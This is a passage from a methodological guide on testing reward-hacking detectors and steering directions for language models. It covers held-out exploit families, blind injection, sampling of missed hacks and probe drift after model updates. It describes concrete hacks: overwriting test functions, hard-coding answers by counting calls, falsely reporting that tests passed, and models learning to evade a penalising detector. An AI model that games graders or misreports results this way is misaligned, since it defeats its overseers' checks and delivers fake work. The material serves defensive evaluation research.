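The two teams may have read the same papers, in which case the designers will already know the "new" families. Each designer should therefore keep a list of the exploits they have read about, and the keeper should compare these lists with the test families after the freeze.

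The hacks may also be unlike those that RL produces. The contest was for lies that would be hard to detect with current methods. Such lies make a good stress test, but a detector's score on them is not an estimate of how many ordinary lies it would catch.

Prompting agents to hack can produce many examples cheaply, but the hacks may be less varied than they look. For *Terminal Wrench*, researchers asked agents to find ways past the checks on 1,860 tasks and ran more than 40,000 trials. Of the 3,632 exploit trajectories in the final dataset, 2,243 have the label "hollow implementation". A trajectory can also have several labels, so a tester can't treat each label as a separate family of hacks.

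The designers may dispute the separate team's labels too. EleutherAI objected that the contest's definition of a lie covered cases where the model wasn't trying to mislead anyone. In one example, a model announced that it would give a deceptive answer "for the purpose of this exercise" and then said that Ankara is in Luxembourg. Teams should agree on how to label such cases before scoring.

### Divide known families before anyone designs

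A team that can't pay for new hacks can keep some known ones from its designers:

1. A coordinator who will not work on the detector lists the known families and groups near-copies together, such as hard-coding and special-casing.
2. Each designer records which exploits they already know. The coordinator can hold back only families that none of them knows.
3. The coordinator chooses among those groups at random, keeps some for the test and gives the rest to the designers.
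4. The designers build and freeze the detector, and the coordinator tests it on the families held back.

Withholding some known hacks from the designers takes little more than a coordinator's time. EleutherAI's 26 exploit types would be convenient for this. The easiest only requires inserting a particular string as a comment. In one of the hardest, the grader calculates the expected outputs from the same inputs that it passes to the solution, so the solution can replace those inputs with ones whose answers it knows. EleutherAI's researchers knew all 26 types, because they were testing whether models would generalize. To test a detector, a coordinator would give 13 types to the designers and withhold the other 13. If the detector caught all 13 withheld types, and they were a fair sample, the result would support a lower bound of 79% on the share of types it can catch.

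In a later version of the set, EleutherAI dropped two types that produced poor problems and used 14 for training and 10 for testing. With 10 test types, the bound falls to 74%.

EleutherAI also warns that its training and test exploits were very similar in style, format and genre. They all rely on a deliberate flaw in a programming problem, and hints in the problem description help the model find it. A detector could do well on all the test types and still fail on a hack that a model discovers without hints.

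This protocol fails if a designer has forgotten reading about an exploit or hears about it from a colleague. It is also hard to repeat, because the designers will want to study the hacks their detector missed.

Two design teams could each build a detector using a different half of the families and test it on the other half. This would give a result for every family, but from two different detectors, so the combined result would be better evidence about the teams' general approach than about either detector.

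### Leave one family out

Even when the designers know every family, they can leave each one out of training in turn:

1. Fix the recipe for building the detector.
2. Remove one family's examples, its near-copies, any prompt that describes it and any rule written to catch it.
3. Rebuild the detector, using only the remaining families to choose the layer and threshold.
4. Test it on the missing family.
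5. Repeat for every family and report each result.

The only significant extra work is one rebuild per family. Quan and colleagues did the equivalent with whole datasets, excluding the left-out dataset from training, validation, threshold selection and the choice of which saved version to test. They acknowledge that an example similar to one in the left-out dataset could still appear in another dataset or in the language model's pretraining text.

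They also show how a holdout can lose its independence. After their detector did badly on School of Reward Hacks, they tried a different training method, still excluding that dataset from training. The AUROC was about 0.018 higher than the untrained model's, a difference that was not statistically significant. They present the result only as a case study. Even a large gain would have needed confirmation on another dataset, because they chose the experiment after seeing the failure.

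Leaving out a family's data does not remove what the designers know about it. Suppose they notice that models usually patch the test reports near the end of a response, and so design a probe that gives the last tokens more weight. The probe will keep this advantage even if they remove every example of a patched report.

### Language models may have seen the exploits too

Designers who have never read about the test exploits may still train their probe on them without realizing it if they use a language model to generate training examples. Suppose they ask a model for 1,000 varied examples of reward hacking and do not mention the test families. If the model's training data included papers about those families, some of its examples may belong to them.

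Designers often use language models this way. Claude models wrote Ustaomeroglu and Qu's training transcripts, the transcripts in the TRACE benchmark, and most of the hints in EleutherAI's later exploit set. Deshpande and colleagues, who built TRACE, encourage anyone extending their method to have people thoroughly analyze the generated samples. The same risk arises if a coding agent helps design the detector or a language model is the detector.

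A team can reduce the risk in several ways:

- Record the version of every language model and the date its training data ends. Test on families that nobody had published by then.
- Turn off web search while the model writes examples or code.
- Have the keeper search the generated examples for the test families. If the keeper deleted the matches, the designers could work out what the test contains, so it is better to move those families to the "known" group.

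Asking the model which exploits it knows is not enough, because it may fail to mention one and still write examples of it.

### What each test allows a developer to claim

| What the designers and their tools had seen | Protocol | Strongest claim if the detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| examples of the test families | split by problem | It catches these families on new problems. |
| descriptions of the families, but no examples in the training data | leave one family out | The recipe works on a family without examples of it, if the designers know about it. |
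| nothing the designers had read, but their language model may have | any | It catches families that the designers did not know, possibly with help from published examples. |
| nothing, and the families come from an existing list | divide known families | It catches unfamiliar families similar to those on the list. |
| nothing, and another team produced the families | separate team | It catches unfamiliar families of the kinds that team could produce and verify. |
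| nothing, and the families emerged after the freeze | freeze, then train | It catches new families that emerge in similar training and that reviewers can recognize. |

If a familiar exploit turns up after the freeze, testers should report it separately from the new families. Each claim also needs enough families to support it, even if they all emerged after the freeze.

### Blind injection

Astronomers who look for gravitational waves have tested their detection methods on signals that the analysts didn't know were fake. In September 2010, the LIGO and Virgo detectors recorded what looked like two dense objects spiraling into each other. Analysts studied the signal for months and drafted a paper. In March 2011, they learned from a sealed envelope that a small group had created the signal by moving the detectors' mirrors. Everyone had known such a *blind injection* was possible, but only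 the small group knew whether one had happened.

A developer could test the monitoring of an RL run in a similar way:

1. A keeper prepares hacks from families that the monitoring team has not seen, using the same model and kinds of problem as the real run.
2. The keeper publishes a hash of the list of fake cases and adds them to the monitoring queue at random times, without letting them affect training.
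3. The team handles every alarm as usual.
4. On a date fixed in advance, the keeper reveals the list. The team then counts how many cases the detector flagged, how many the reviewers confirmed and how many led to action.

This tests the detector and the people who review its alarms. If a monitor correctly flagged a replaced bash program but a reviewer dismissed the alarm as a setup error, an ordinary test would still count the hack as caught.

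The fake cases must have no giveaway, such as unusual formatting or timestamps. The keeper should inject nothing in some periods, so the team can't assume that a strange alarm is a test. The keeper also needs authority to end the exercise early if the team is about to stop an expensive training run because of a fake hack.

Blind injection does not produce new hacks, so the keeper has to get them from one of the other protocols. The choice of protocol also determines what the developer can claim.

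### Check what the detector missed

Testers can score a detector on an unforeseen hack only if someone recognizes the hack. If they review only the responses that the detector flags, they will count every hack it misses as a legitimate response, and the detector will appear to catch every hack. They therefore also need to review a random sample of the responses it doesn't flag.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used fixed rules to find exploits in logs of agents doing multi-step tasks, then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, in which the agent had listed a directory but not used what it found. None of the unflagged runs was a hack, but with only 50 checked, up to 5.8% of all unflagged runs could still be hacks, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.5% would take about 600 checks that found no hacks. Thaman also warns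 that the rules may miss strategies that future models invent.

Reviewers can find more of the hacks a detector missed by checking a larger share of the responses that scored just below the threshold. They then need to adjust the estimate for this uneven sampling. For example, if a detector flags 500 of 10,000 responses and 430 of those are hacks, any missed hacks are among the other 9,500, and reviewers would check a larger share of those that scored closest to the threshold.

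| Unflagged responses | Total | Checked | Hacks found | Estimated hacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just below the threshold | 500 | 100 | 8 | 500 × 8/100 = 40 |
| low scores | 9,000 | 300 | 1 | 9,000 × 1/300 = 30 |

The estimated detection rate is 430 / (430 + 70) = 86%. If the reviewers had missed the single hack they found among the low scores, the estimate would have been 91%. Reviewers should not see the detector's scores, since they might examine high-scoring responses more carefully.

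A stricter verifier can help reviewers find hacks that nobody has described. EleutherAI runs every solution through both a flawed verifier and a secure one, and investigates solutions that pass only the flawed one. However, many of the solutions flagged this way in EleutherAI's RL runs were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed verifier's tests didn't cover. The method also misses hacks that fail both verifiers, so reviewers still need the random sample.

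Another option is to plant opportunities to hack. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave models text games with a simulated file system that contained temptations, such as a hidden solution or an opponent's instructions. A program recorded a hack whenever a model used one. The average hack rate across 12 models ranged from 3.8% for editing an opponent's instructions to 34.8% for exploiting a bug in the game. The labels need no human judgment, but they miss any hack that doesn't use a planted opportunity.

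Human review is slow but sometimes necessary. The research organization METR was already using language models to monitor its evaluations when it realized it had no reliable labels for checking those monitors. METR's *MALT* (2025) fills this gap with manually reviewed transcripts of natural and prompted misbehavior, plus many confirmed honest runs.

Even careful reviewers will disagree about labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. Testers should have two people label each doubtful case independently and report how much the detector's score depends on whose labels they use.

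### Objections from research on deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the labeled examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three problems:

- **The behavior may be a reflex.** In one experiment, a model learned through RL to write more critical summaries of loan applications from people of certain nationalities, which got past a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality. It may have planned this, or it may only have learned a habit of wording.
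- **The model may be playing a role.** When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret agent guarding documents, it lied to "the President" in a reply full of stage directions.
- **The prompt may change what the model believes.** Gemini models told that they were Qwen, a different model, kept saying so under ordinary questioning. They may not have been lying.

These problems are less serious for reward hacking, because a replaced test file is a hack whatever the model believed. But they matter if a developer claims to detect an *intention* to cheat. The *Terminal Wrench* agents, for example, were asked to hack, so a probe trained on their activations might only learn to recognize obedience to that request.

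Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problems and conclude that all are useful but none is enough. They apply to reward hacking as follows:

| Workaround | How it could help | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| look for statements the model knows are false | catches claims such as "all tests pass" after a failed test | many hacks involve no false statement, and testers must still establish what the model believes |
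| take labels from the written reasoning | gives clear labels when the model states its plan | misses hacks that the model doesn't mention |
| fine-tune a model to have a known belief or behavior | testers know what they tried to teach | the model may have learned only a reflex |
| study natural behavior | RL produces concrete actions, such as edited tests | the motive is often unclear |
| train on simple cases and hope the detector generalizes | it may work | testers need labeled examples of harder cases to find out |

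Labels based on written reasoning would miss many early hacks. While fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the model's exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no such words in their reasoning. Later, when hacking was more common, this fell to 16.7% of 192 exploits.

A separate team that supplies lies must also prove that the model believed something other than what it said, and any such proof is itself a way to detect the lie. The team can therefore supply only lies that some method can verify. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide beliefs that were still visible in their written reasoning. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving report that a judge reading this reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, while detectors that used activations or output probabilities did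 much worse on these models than on lies that models had been prompted to tell. They attribute part of the judge's success to their verification method, which favored beliefs that appear in written reasoning.

Testers can reduce this bias by labeling cases with evidence that the detector doesn't use. If the detector reads the model's reasoning, they can label hacks from the final files and a stricter grader. If it reads the files, they can use the reasoning and a replay of the agent's actions. They should also report a separate score for each way of finding hacks. Hacks that no method reveals will still be missing from the test.

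### Estimate how much is still unseen

Testers can use the rarest hack families they have found to estimate how often new families will appear. This method is called *Good-Turing estimation*.

Suppose testers complete 40 independent RL runs and list the exploit families in each. In seven of the runs, they find a family that appears in none of the other 39. The estimate is

chance that the next run shows a new family ≈ 7 / 40 = 17.5%

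To see why, imagine that one of the 40 runs had come last. The testers would have found a new family in it only if none of the other 39 runs contained that family. Seven of the runs contain such a family, and any of the 40 was equally likely to come last, so the chance of finding a new family in the last run is about 7 in 40. The chance for a 41st run should be slightly lower, since the testers will have seen one more run by then.

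The estimate is rough. Even if each run contains only one family, the typical error could be almost 1/√40, or 16 percentage points.

Testers must count the runs in which each family of hacks appears, not the transcripts. If each run produces 1,000 hacks, a family found in only one run may appear in hundreds of transcripts. Hardly any family would then appear in just one transcript, so the estimate of how often new families appear would be close to zero, even though almost one run in five produces a new one.

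The result becomes more useful when testers combine it with separate catch rates for known and new families. For simplicity, suppose each run has one main family, and count a run as "caught" if the detector passes on that family. Let u be the chance that the family is new:

share of future runs caught = (1 − u) × c_known + u × c_new

With u = 17.5% and a catch rate of 98% for known families, the result depends on how well the detector does on new ones:

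| Evidence about new families | Catch rate assumed for new families | Share of future runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 81% |
| passed on 3 of 3 | 37% | 87% |
| passed on 12 of 12 | 78% | 94% |

The middle column uses the 95% lower bounds for new families but best estimates for u and the rate for known families, so the final figures are cautious estimates rather than 95% bounds.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

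- **Future runs resemble past ones.** This fails if the model's behavior changes. At EleutherAI's first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts produced only two exploits, each of a different type. Good-Turing would put the chance of a new type in the next attempt at 2 in 10,000. After more fine-tuning on exploits, the model was hacking in 44% of attempts on problems with four types of exploit that it had not used at all before the 25th training step.
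- **The runs are independent.** Forty runs of one model in one environment may all find the same easy exploit, and would reveal little about other environments.
- **Reviewers recognize the families.** The estimate leaves out any family that they would mistake for honest work.
- **The grouping rule stays the same.** Narrower families produce more that appear only once, which raises the estimate.
- **The new families in the test resemble those that will appear later.** If a separate team chose unusually difficult hacks, the catch rate for new families will probably be too low. If it chose hacks that were easy to notice, the rate will probably be too high.

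## Test a steering direction by the same standard

A steering direction, like a detector, needs to be tested on hacks its designers haven't seen. But saying that a steering direction works is a stronger claim, because a detector only has to pick up something that accompanies hacking, while steering has to make the model hack less than it would if developers left its activations alone.

An activation pattern that accompanies hacking may not cause it. Meek and colleagues found that their model's activations when it decided to hack had a lot in common with those when it declined to, apparently because both decisions come shortly before the model acts. A detector could gain accuracy from that shared part, but steering against it might only delay the next action.

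Developers also have more to tune, because besides the layer they choose how strongly to steer, at which tokens, and whether to steer all the time or only when a monitor's score is high. To find out whether steering worked, they then need a detector to identify which steered responses are hacks. If that detector misses a kind of hack, the developers will think steering has removed it.

### Steering away from three known exploits

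Ustaomeroglu and Qu used their monitor, called RET, to steer GPT-OSS-20B after it had learned to hack. At each token where the monitor's score was above 0.5, they moved the activation h at the eleventh layer in three steps:

h ← h + (α × h̄ / 3) × g / ‖g‖

Here g is the direction in which the monitor's score rises fastest, h̄ is the average length of an activation, and α is the steering strength. A negative α lowers the score. At α = −1, the three steps together can move an activation by as much as h̄, which is a large change.

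The test used 64 held-out problems, and the model had previously hacked on half of them. The model wrote one new response per problem at each steering strength. Without steering, 24 responses (37.5%) contained one of the three listed exploits, and 12 passed the tests without one. At α = −1, no response contained a listed exploit and 14 passed, including the responses to all 12 problems solved without an exploit before. However, more responses ended without an answer.

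Chance is very unlikely to explain the reduction. On 24 problems, exactly one of the two responses was a hack, and every time it was the unsteered one. If steering made no difference, the hack would be equally likely to be either response, and the probability of this result would be 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million.

The zero is less certain. With no hacks in 64 responses, the 95% upper limit on the rate of listed exploits is 1 − 0.05^(1/64), or 4.6%. That limit assumes the strength was fixed in advance, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried several strengths on the same 64 problems. Replacing 0.05 with 0.05/m allows for picking the best of m settings. This raises the limit to 7.9% for ten settings and to 10.7% for all 68 combinations of method and strength that they compared. The correction is probably too strict, because a separate review found no exploit code at any of five strengths from −1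 to −4.

The sample of retained passes is also small. Steering kept all 12 of 12 correct solutions, which gives a lower bound of 78% on the retention rate, so it could still ruin about one correct solution in five.

Steering with a simple linear probe, switched on in the same way, did just as well at α = −1. At stronger settings, RET left more correct answers than the probe did. Steering with a difference-of-means direction at α = −2 also had a hack rate of zero, because it produced no readable text.

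### A direction built from everyday sentences

All three exploits appeared in the text used to train RET. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, built a direction without examples of the hack they wanted to prevent. They used RL to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode programming problems. The models could overwrite `run_tests()`, the function that checked their solutions, as in Wong and colleagues' coding environment.

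The direction came from pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with coding. In one pair, a support worker either closes tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closed tickets, or fixes the underlying problem. Wu and Tang averaged the differences in activations over 60 pairs, and the resulting "shortcut" direction ranked all 20 remaining pairs correctly. They also built directions for deception and evaluation awareness, but chose the shortcut direction because its scores followed the hacking rate most closely, so knowledge of the hack still influenced their choice.

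They compared two ways of using the direction during training. One was to steer the model against it while the model wrote its training responses. The other was to reduce the reward for responses that scored high on it, by either a subtraction or a proportional discount.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
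| loophole open, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| steering during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| reward cut, subtraction | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| reward cut, proportional | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| loophole closed, no intervention | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The hack rates are for finished models with the loophole open, and the solve rates are for the same models with it closed.

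The proportional reward cut worked far better than steering. Wu and Tang suggest this is because steering plays no part in the training update, so the model can still learn a way around the blocked direction. But the comparison is uneven, because they tried several penalty strengths on Phi-4-mini and reported one that worked. At half that strength, the hack rate was 84.0%, worse than with steering. They used the same strength on Llama without retuning it, so the Llama result is the fairer comparison.

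They also did not try a random direction. As written, their method takes each response's score from the last token of the prompt, which all responses to the same problem share. Those responses would then all get the same score and no penalty, so anyone repeating the experiment would first need to find out which token the score came from.

The length of training also matters. Without intervention, both models first rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked the answers, and the models' solutions failed. The models mostly stopped hacking between about steps 10 and 25, then resumed with tests that only print a success message. An experimenter who stopped training at step 20 could have concluded that almost any intervention had reduced the hacking.

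### When a new exploit looks like success

Wu and Tang counted a response as a hack if it rewrote the test function. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched for three text patterns. If steering makes a model switch from a listed exploit to an unlisted one, the measured hack rate falls to zero, and the pass rate looks good because the new hacks count as correct solutions.

At least one steered response fits this description. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had Claude Sonnet 5 review the responses without knowing which ones came from steered runs. On a problem called *Encoded Message*, at α = −2, the submitted code ignored its input, counted how often it had been called, and returned stored answers in the order of the tests. It passed every recorded test and matched none of the three patterns, so by the main criteria it was an honest success. The case does not prove that steering caused the switch to stored answers,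 since the unsteered model sometimes proposed them too. A tester could check this by comparing how often hard-coding occurs with and without steering.

This made-up example shows how to separate real suppression from a switch. Each column describes 200 responses to the same problems.

| Responses | No steering | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| contain a listed exploit | 80 | 0 | 0 |
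| pass the original grader | 120 | 44 | 118 |
| pass new tests in a secure grader | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| pass only the original grader | 80 | 2 | 77 |

Under direction B, 77 responses still earn a reward they don't deserve, even though both directions eliminate hacking as judged by the list. A tester can find these responses by comparing the two graders, as EleutherAI does. Running the secure tests in a random order with new inputs would also have exposed the call counter in *Encoded Message*.

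Using the monitor's score as the outcome would be even more circular, since RET steering lowers that score by design. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, show that a model with a higher score of this kind can exploit less often. They put fine-tuned models in a text-based household game with extra actions, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. A version of Qwen trained only on hacking examples had an average monitor score of 0.97, but only 1.9% of its actions were exploits. A version trained on half as many hacking examples scored 0.89, and 45% of its actions were exploits.

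Wilhelm and Kao therefore judged steering by the model's actions. Steering against a reward-hacking direction reduced easy-grader choices in three versions trained on mixed data, but the effect was not universal, and they call the experiment a probe of the direction rather than a mitigation. Their outcome measure is independent of the monitor, but it is still limited to a list of exploits, the ones they planted.

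### A test that can tell the difference

1. Compute the direction from some exploit families. Keep the others, and anything very similar to them, for the test.
2. Choose the layer, the strength and the rule for when to steer on development problems, then freeze them.
3. On new problems, collect responses from the unsteered model and the steered model. Also push the model equally hard, at the same tokens, along 19 unrelated directions.
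4. Run every solution through the original grader and through new tests in a secure grader.
5. Mix the responses and have people review a random sample from each group without knowing which group it came from.
6. For each group, report how many responses contain no answer and how well the model does on ordinary tasks.

If the chosen direction were no better than the unrelated ones, the chance that it would beat all 19 is 1 in 20.

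Human reviewers are still needed, both for hacks that fail both graders and because a language model may miss the same things the designers did. Claude Sonnet 5, which reviewed the steered responses, had also written RET's training examples. Steering can leave odd wording that reveals a response was steered, so it helps that some of the responses in the mix were steered with unrelated directions.

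Another way to avoid a list of exploits is to use tasks that nobody can solve honestly. Meek and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with corrupted tests, where any solution that passes must be a hack. They fitted the direction on 24 tasks, used eight others to choose settings, and tested on 30 more, twice each. The unsteered model hacked in 27% of the 60 runs. At nine settings of a difference-of-means direction, it hacked in 0% to 10%. It also solved 70% to 77% of the uncorrupted versions of the tasks, compared with 75% without steering.

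This is the cleanest measurement of the outcome in any of these studies, and reporting every setting leaves little reason to suspect a lucky choice of setting. But the sample is small, so zero hacks in 60 runs gives an upper limit of 4.9% on the hack rate, or 9.5% if the two attempts at each task always agree. Results on impossible tasks are also weak evidence about hacks that a model uses when an honest solution exists.

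A list of principles in the prompt did about as well as steering, with a hack rate of 2%. Adding one sentence that told the model to disregard such rules undid most of the improvement. Meek and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer steering, but they did not report how the steered model responds to the same sentence.

### Check what else the push does

Random directions are a weak control for a steering direction. Activations in GPT-OSS-20B have 2,880 dimensions, and a random direction in that space typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√2,880, or 0.02, with any given direction. Steering along a random direction therefore hardly moves the activations along any meaningful one, so a meaningful but unrelated direction is a stricter control.

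Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran both controls in *Breaking Bad*. They built a "task badness" direction from 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved hacking. They then subtracted it while Qwen3.6-27B worked on an impossible coding task.

| Direction subtracted, at equal strength | Runs that cheated |
|---|---|
| none | 97% |
| random | about 97% |
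| nostalgia | 83% |
| impossibility of the task | 80% |
| desperation | 64% |
| task badness | 39% |

Subtracting the nostalgia direction accounts for 14 points of the 58-point drop, which a test with only a random control would have missed. The remaining effect is large, but all these runs used the same task, so they count as only one observation in support of a claim about new problems.

At twice the strength, cheating fell to zero because the model misread its failures as successes. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed when the output showed a failure. The usual capability check did not reveal this because it used the ordinary version of the task, where reporting a pass was correct. The model solved that version in all 20 runs. A capability check for steering should therefore include tasks that require the model to find and fix its own mistakes.

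A model that writes nothing can't hack, so missing answers can lower the hack rate. Testers should report the rate both among all responses and among those with an answer. In their RL experiments, Wong and colleagues count a model as hacking if its share of correct answers falls below half of what it was before training. They also measure performance with the loophole disabled, so undetected hacks can't raise it.

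### Hacking in general or one exploit

A direction can reduce hacking without representing it. When the task-badness direction was subtracted at moderate strengths, the model still identified the tests as impossible but kept trying honest fixes until it reached the submission limit. The direction seems to affect how long the model persists, and the model might have cheated later if the limit had been higher. Similarly, Meek and colleagues found that pushing against their hacking direction also made the model more likely to finish and submit.

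The claim that a direction represents hacking in general would need several kinds of evidence:

- Directions computed from different exploit families each suppress the other families, as measured without a list of exploits.
- Adding the direction makes the model hack more, including in ways that were absent from the data behind it.
- The effect remains after developers remove the parts of the direction that track persistence, distress or readiness to submit.
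- The direction works on enough families that its designers had never seen.

Published experiments cover parts of this test. Meek and colleagues applied their coding direction to questions from School of Reward Hacks, choosing a new strength on 91 prompts and testing it on the other 309. The hack rate, as scored by a language-model judge, fell from 42% to 28%, a much weaker effect than on code. They also had the model write stories in which a character faces an awkward question. Across six stories, the character lied in 33% of versions without steering, 56% with the strongest push toward hacking and 27% with the strongest push away. But in one story, about an exaggerated résumé, the strongest push away increased lying from 70% to 90%.

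The task-badness results cover more models and exploits. When the direction was subtracted, GPT-OSS-20B's use of a forbidden function that returns the answer fell from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding the direction did not increase hacking. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting it cut cheating on impossible coding tasks from 42% to 20% but had no effect on copying a competitor's work in a business task. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that Gemma may not have classified the copying as cheating because the instructions were ambiguous.

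| Study | How it measured hacking | Unrelated directions as a control | Hacks in the data behind the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | three text patterns, plus a blind language-model review | no | all the tested exploits |
| Wu and Tang | rewriting of the test function | no | everyday shortcuts, no code |
| Wilhelm and Kao | planted actions | no | text answers that game a scoring rule |
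| Meek and colleagues | passing an impossible test; a judge for text | no | coding hacks only |
| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues | test edits, forbidden calls or copying | yes | none |

In every row, the designers knew the test exploits when they made their choices. The results show that steering can greatly reduce hacks developers already know about, sometimes with a direction computed from quite different material. The results don't yet include a success rate for exploit families the designers had not seen.

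## Test again when the model or its training changes

A test result applies to one detector and one version of a model. Developers usually keep training the model afterward, which can make the result outdated in two ways. Training can change the activations that a probe reads, so that the same text gets a different score. It can also change what the model writes, so that the detector is used on hacks and honest answers unlike those in the test. If developers include the detector's score in the reward, both changes may happen faster, because the model then gets a higher reward when the score is low.

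### When the activations move

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often probes stop working after routine updates. Duan trained linear probes on two small open models to recognize harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes requests, and to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models in up to 12 ways and retested the unchanged probes on the same held-out prompts. Some updates *quantized* the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The others fine-tuned the model with a small adapter.

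| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| adapter, separate or merged into the model | −0.037 to −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| adapter trained on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

These percentages cover 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample. The 1,680 fine-tuning combinations come from only four adapters per model, and merging an adapter into the model hardly changed which probes failed. As evidence about fine-tuning in general, they are closer to eight observations than to 1,680, although the contrast with quantization is large and appeared in both models.

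The damage also depended on the task. After all the updates together, 57% of the probes for personal information had lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 8% of the probes that distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. A small drop in AUROC can also come with a larger practical loss. The median AUROC of the harmful-request probes fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

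The information was usually still in the activations. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cases, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Developers can also repair the original probe without labels. They run the same prompts through the old and new models, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply it before the probe. In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired once it regained half of its lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70.

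Duan did not test updates that used RL or probes that looked for reward hacking. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor still worked after 360 steps of RL, so further training does not always make a probe useless. Developers have to measure the effect, and Duan recommends measuring it after every change to a model's weights, with at least a spot check after quantization.

### Training as an adaptive analyst

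When a detector's score is part of the reward, training is like repeatedly querying a test set and adjusting to the answers. In the RL runs of Jiang and colleagues, the model attempted a problem eight times in each of 120 steps, so the training algorithm received 960 exact scores. Each update affected the next attempts.

This comparison helps developers notice less obvious queries, such as using a detector to filter training data, or using its score to stop a run early or choose which saved model to release.

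However, the bounds for adaptive data analysis do not apply during training, because they assume a fixed population and every update changes the responses that the model writes. Even an exact measurement of a detector's accuracy on last month's responses would not establish its accuracy on today's. A larger set of old responses would not help, and neither would adding noise to the test scores. Developers need new responses from the updated model, labeled by a method that was not used to train it.

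### How strong a penalty has to be

Jiang and colleagues used their detector as a penalty while training Qwen3-8B. The reward was

reward = R − λψ

where R is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the detector gives a successful cheat a score of 1 and an honest failure a score of 0. The cheat earns 1 − λ and the honest failure earns 0. At λ = 0.5 the cheat still earns more, even though the detector has caught it. At λ = 2 it earns less.

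The results on held-out problems followed this pattern:

| Penalty strength (λ) | Passing solutions that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| none | 82–91% | 5–8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 2–3% | 29–32% |
| 10 | 1–5% | 27–31% |

A separate language-model judge labeled the cheating, so the detector was not scored against its own labels. The detector stayed accurate as the model changed. In a shorter study with the larger Qwen3-14B, it had an AUROC of 0.993 on the model's own responses. But the prompt in all these runs permitted cheating, and Jiang and colleagues warn that longer training or a stronger model could make the detector fail.

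A text-based detector failed under the same kind of pressure. It scored solutions by the words they contained, and at λ = 10 its AUROC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. The detector scored 339 of 344 cheats below 0.5, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that the penalty had worked. An activation-based detector that wasn't used in that training run flagged 96% of the cheats.

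In 2025, Wong and colleagues tried penalties on their test-overwriting loophole, as well as *screening*, which leaves flagged responses out of the training update. With neither, about 79% of responses to held-out problems were hacks. When they used a probe to assign penalties, no training run produced more than three hacks, although the probe classified only about 80% of responses correctly. When they instead used a perfect detector with random errors added to make it 90% accurate, the finished models hacked in 15% of responses on average, because one run learned to hack. Accuracy alone therefore did not predict whether a penalty would work.

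Most of the runs ended either with almost no hacking or with a rate of 40% to 60%. Each run is therefore roughly one observation, and there were only three per setting. The detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and the end of training in the runs that learned to hack, and changed little in the others. There were too few runs to tell whether the loss of accuracy caused the hacking.

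### Changing the response or changing the activations

How a detector enters training also affects whether it still works afterward. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show this by splitting the effect of a penalty into two parts. In simplified form, if s(y) is the detector's score for a response y, and π(y) is the model's probability of writing that response, the gradient of the average score is

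∇E[s(y)] = E[s(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)]

The gradient that lowers a detector's score has two parts. The first makes high-scoring responses less likely, and the second changes the activations so that the same response gets a lower score. *Reward shaping*, which subtracts the score from the reward, uses only the first part. A *direct loss penalty*, which lets the gradient pass through the detector into the model, uses both.

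Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the two methods by training GPT-OSS-20B for 720 steps, twice as long as the run that produced the hacks. With reward shaping, the model lost reward for tokens that the frozen monitor flagged, and a heavily flagged response lost its reward for passing the tests. Hacking stayed close to zero with all three random seeds, and the models solved more held-out problems honestly than models trained without the monitor. A linear probe worked about as well as their monitor, but a run that used a difference-of-means direction collapsed.

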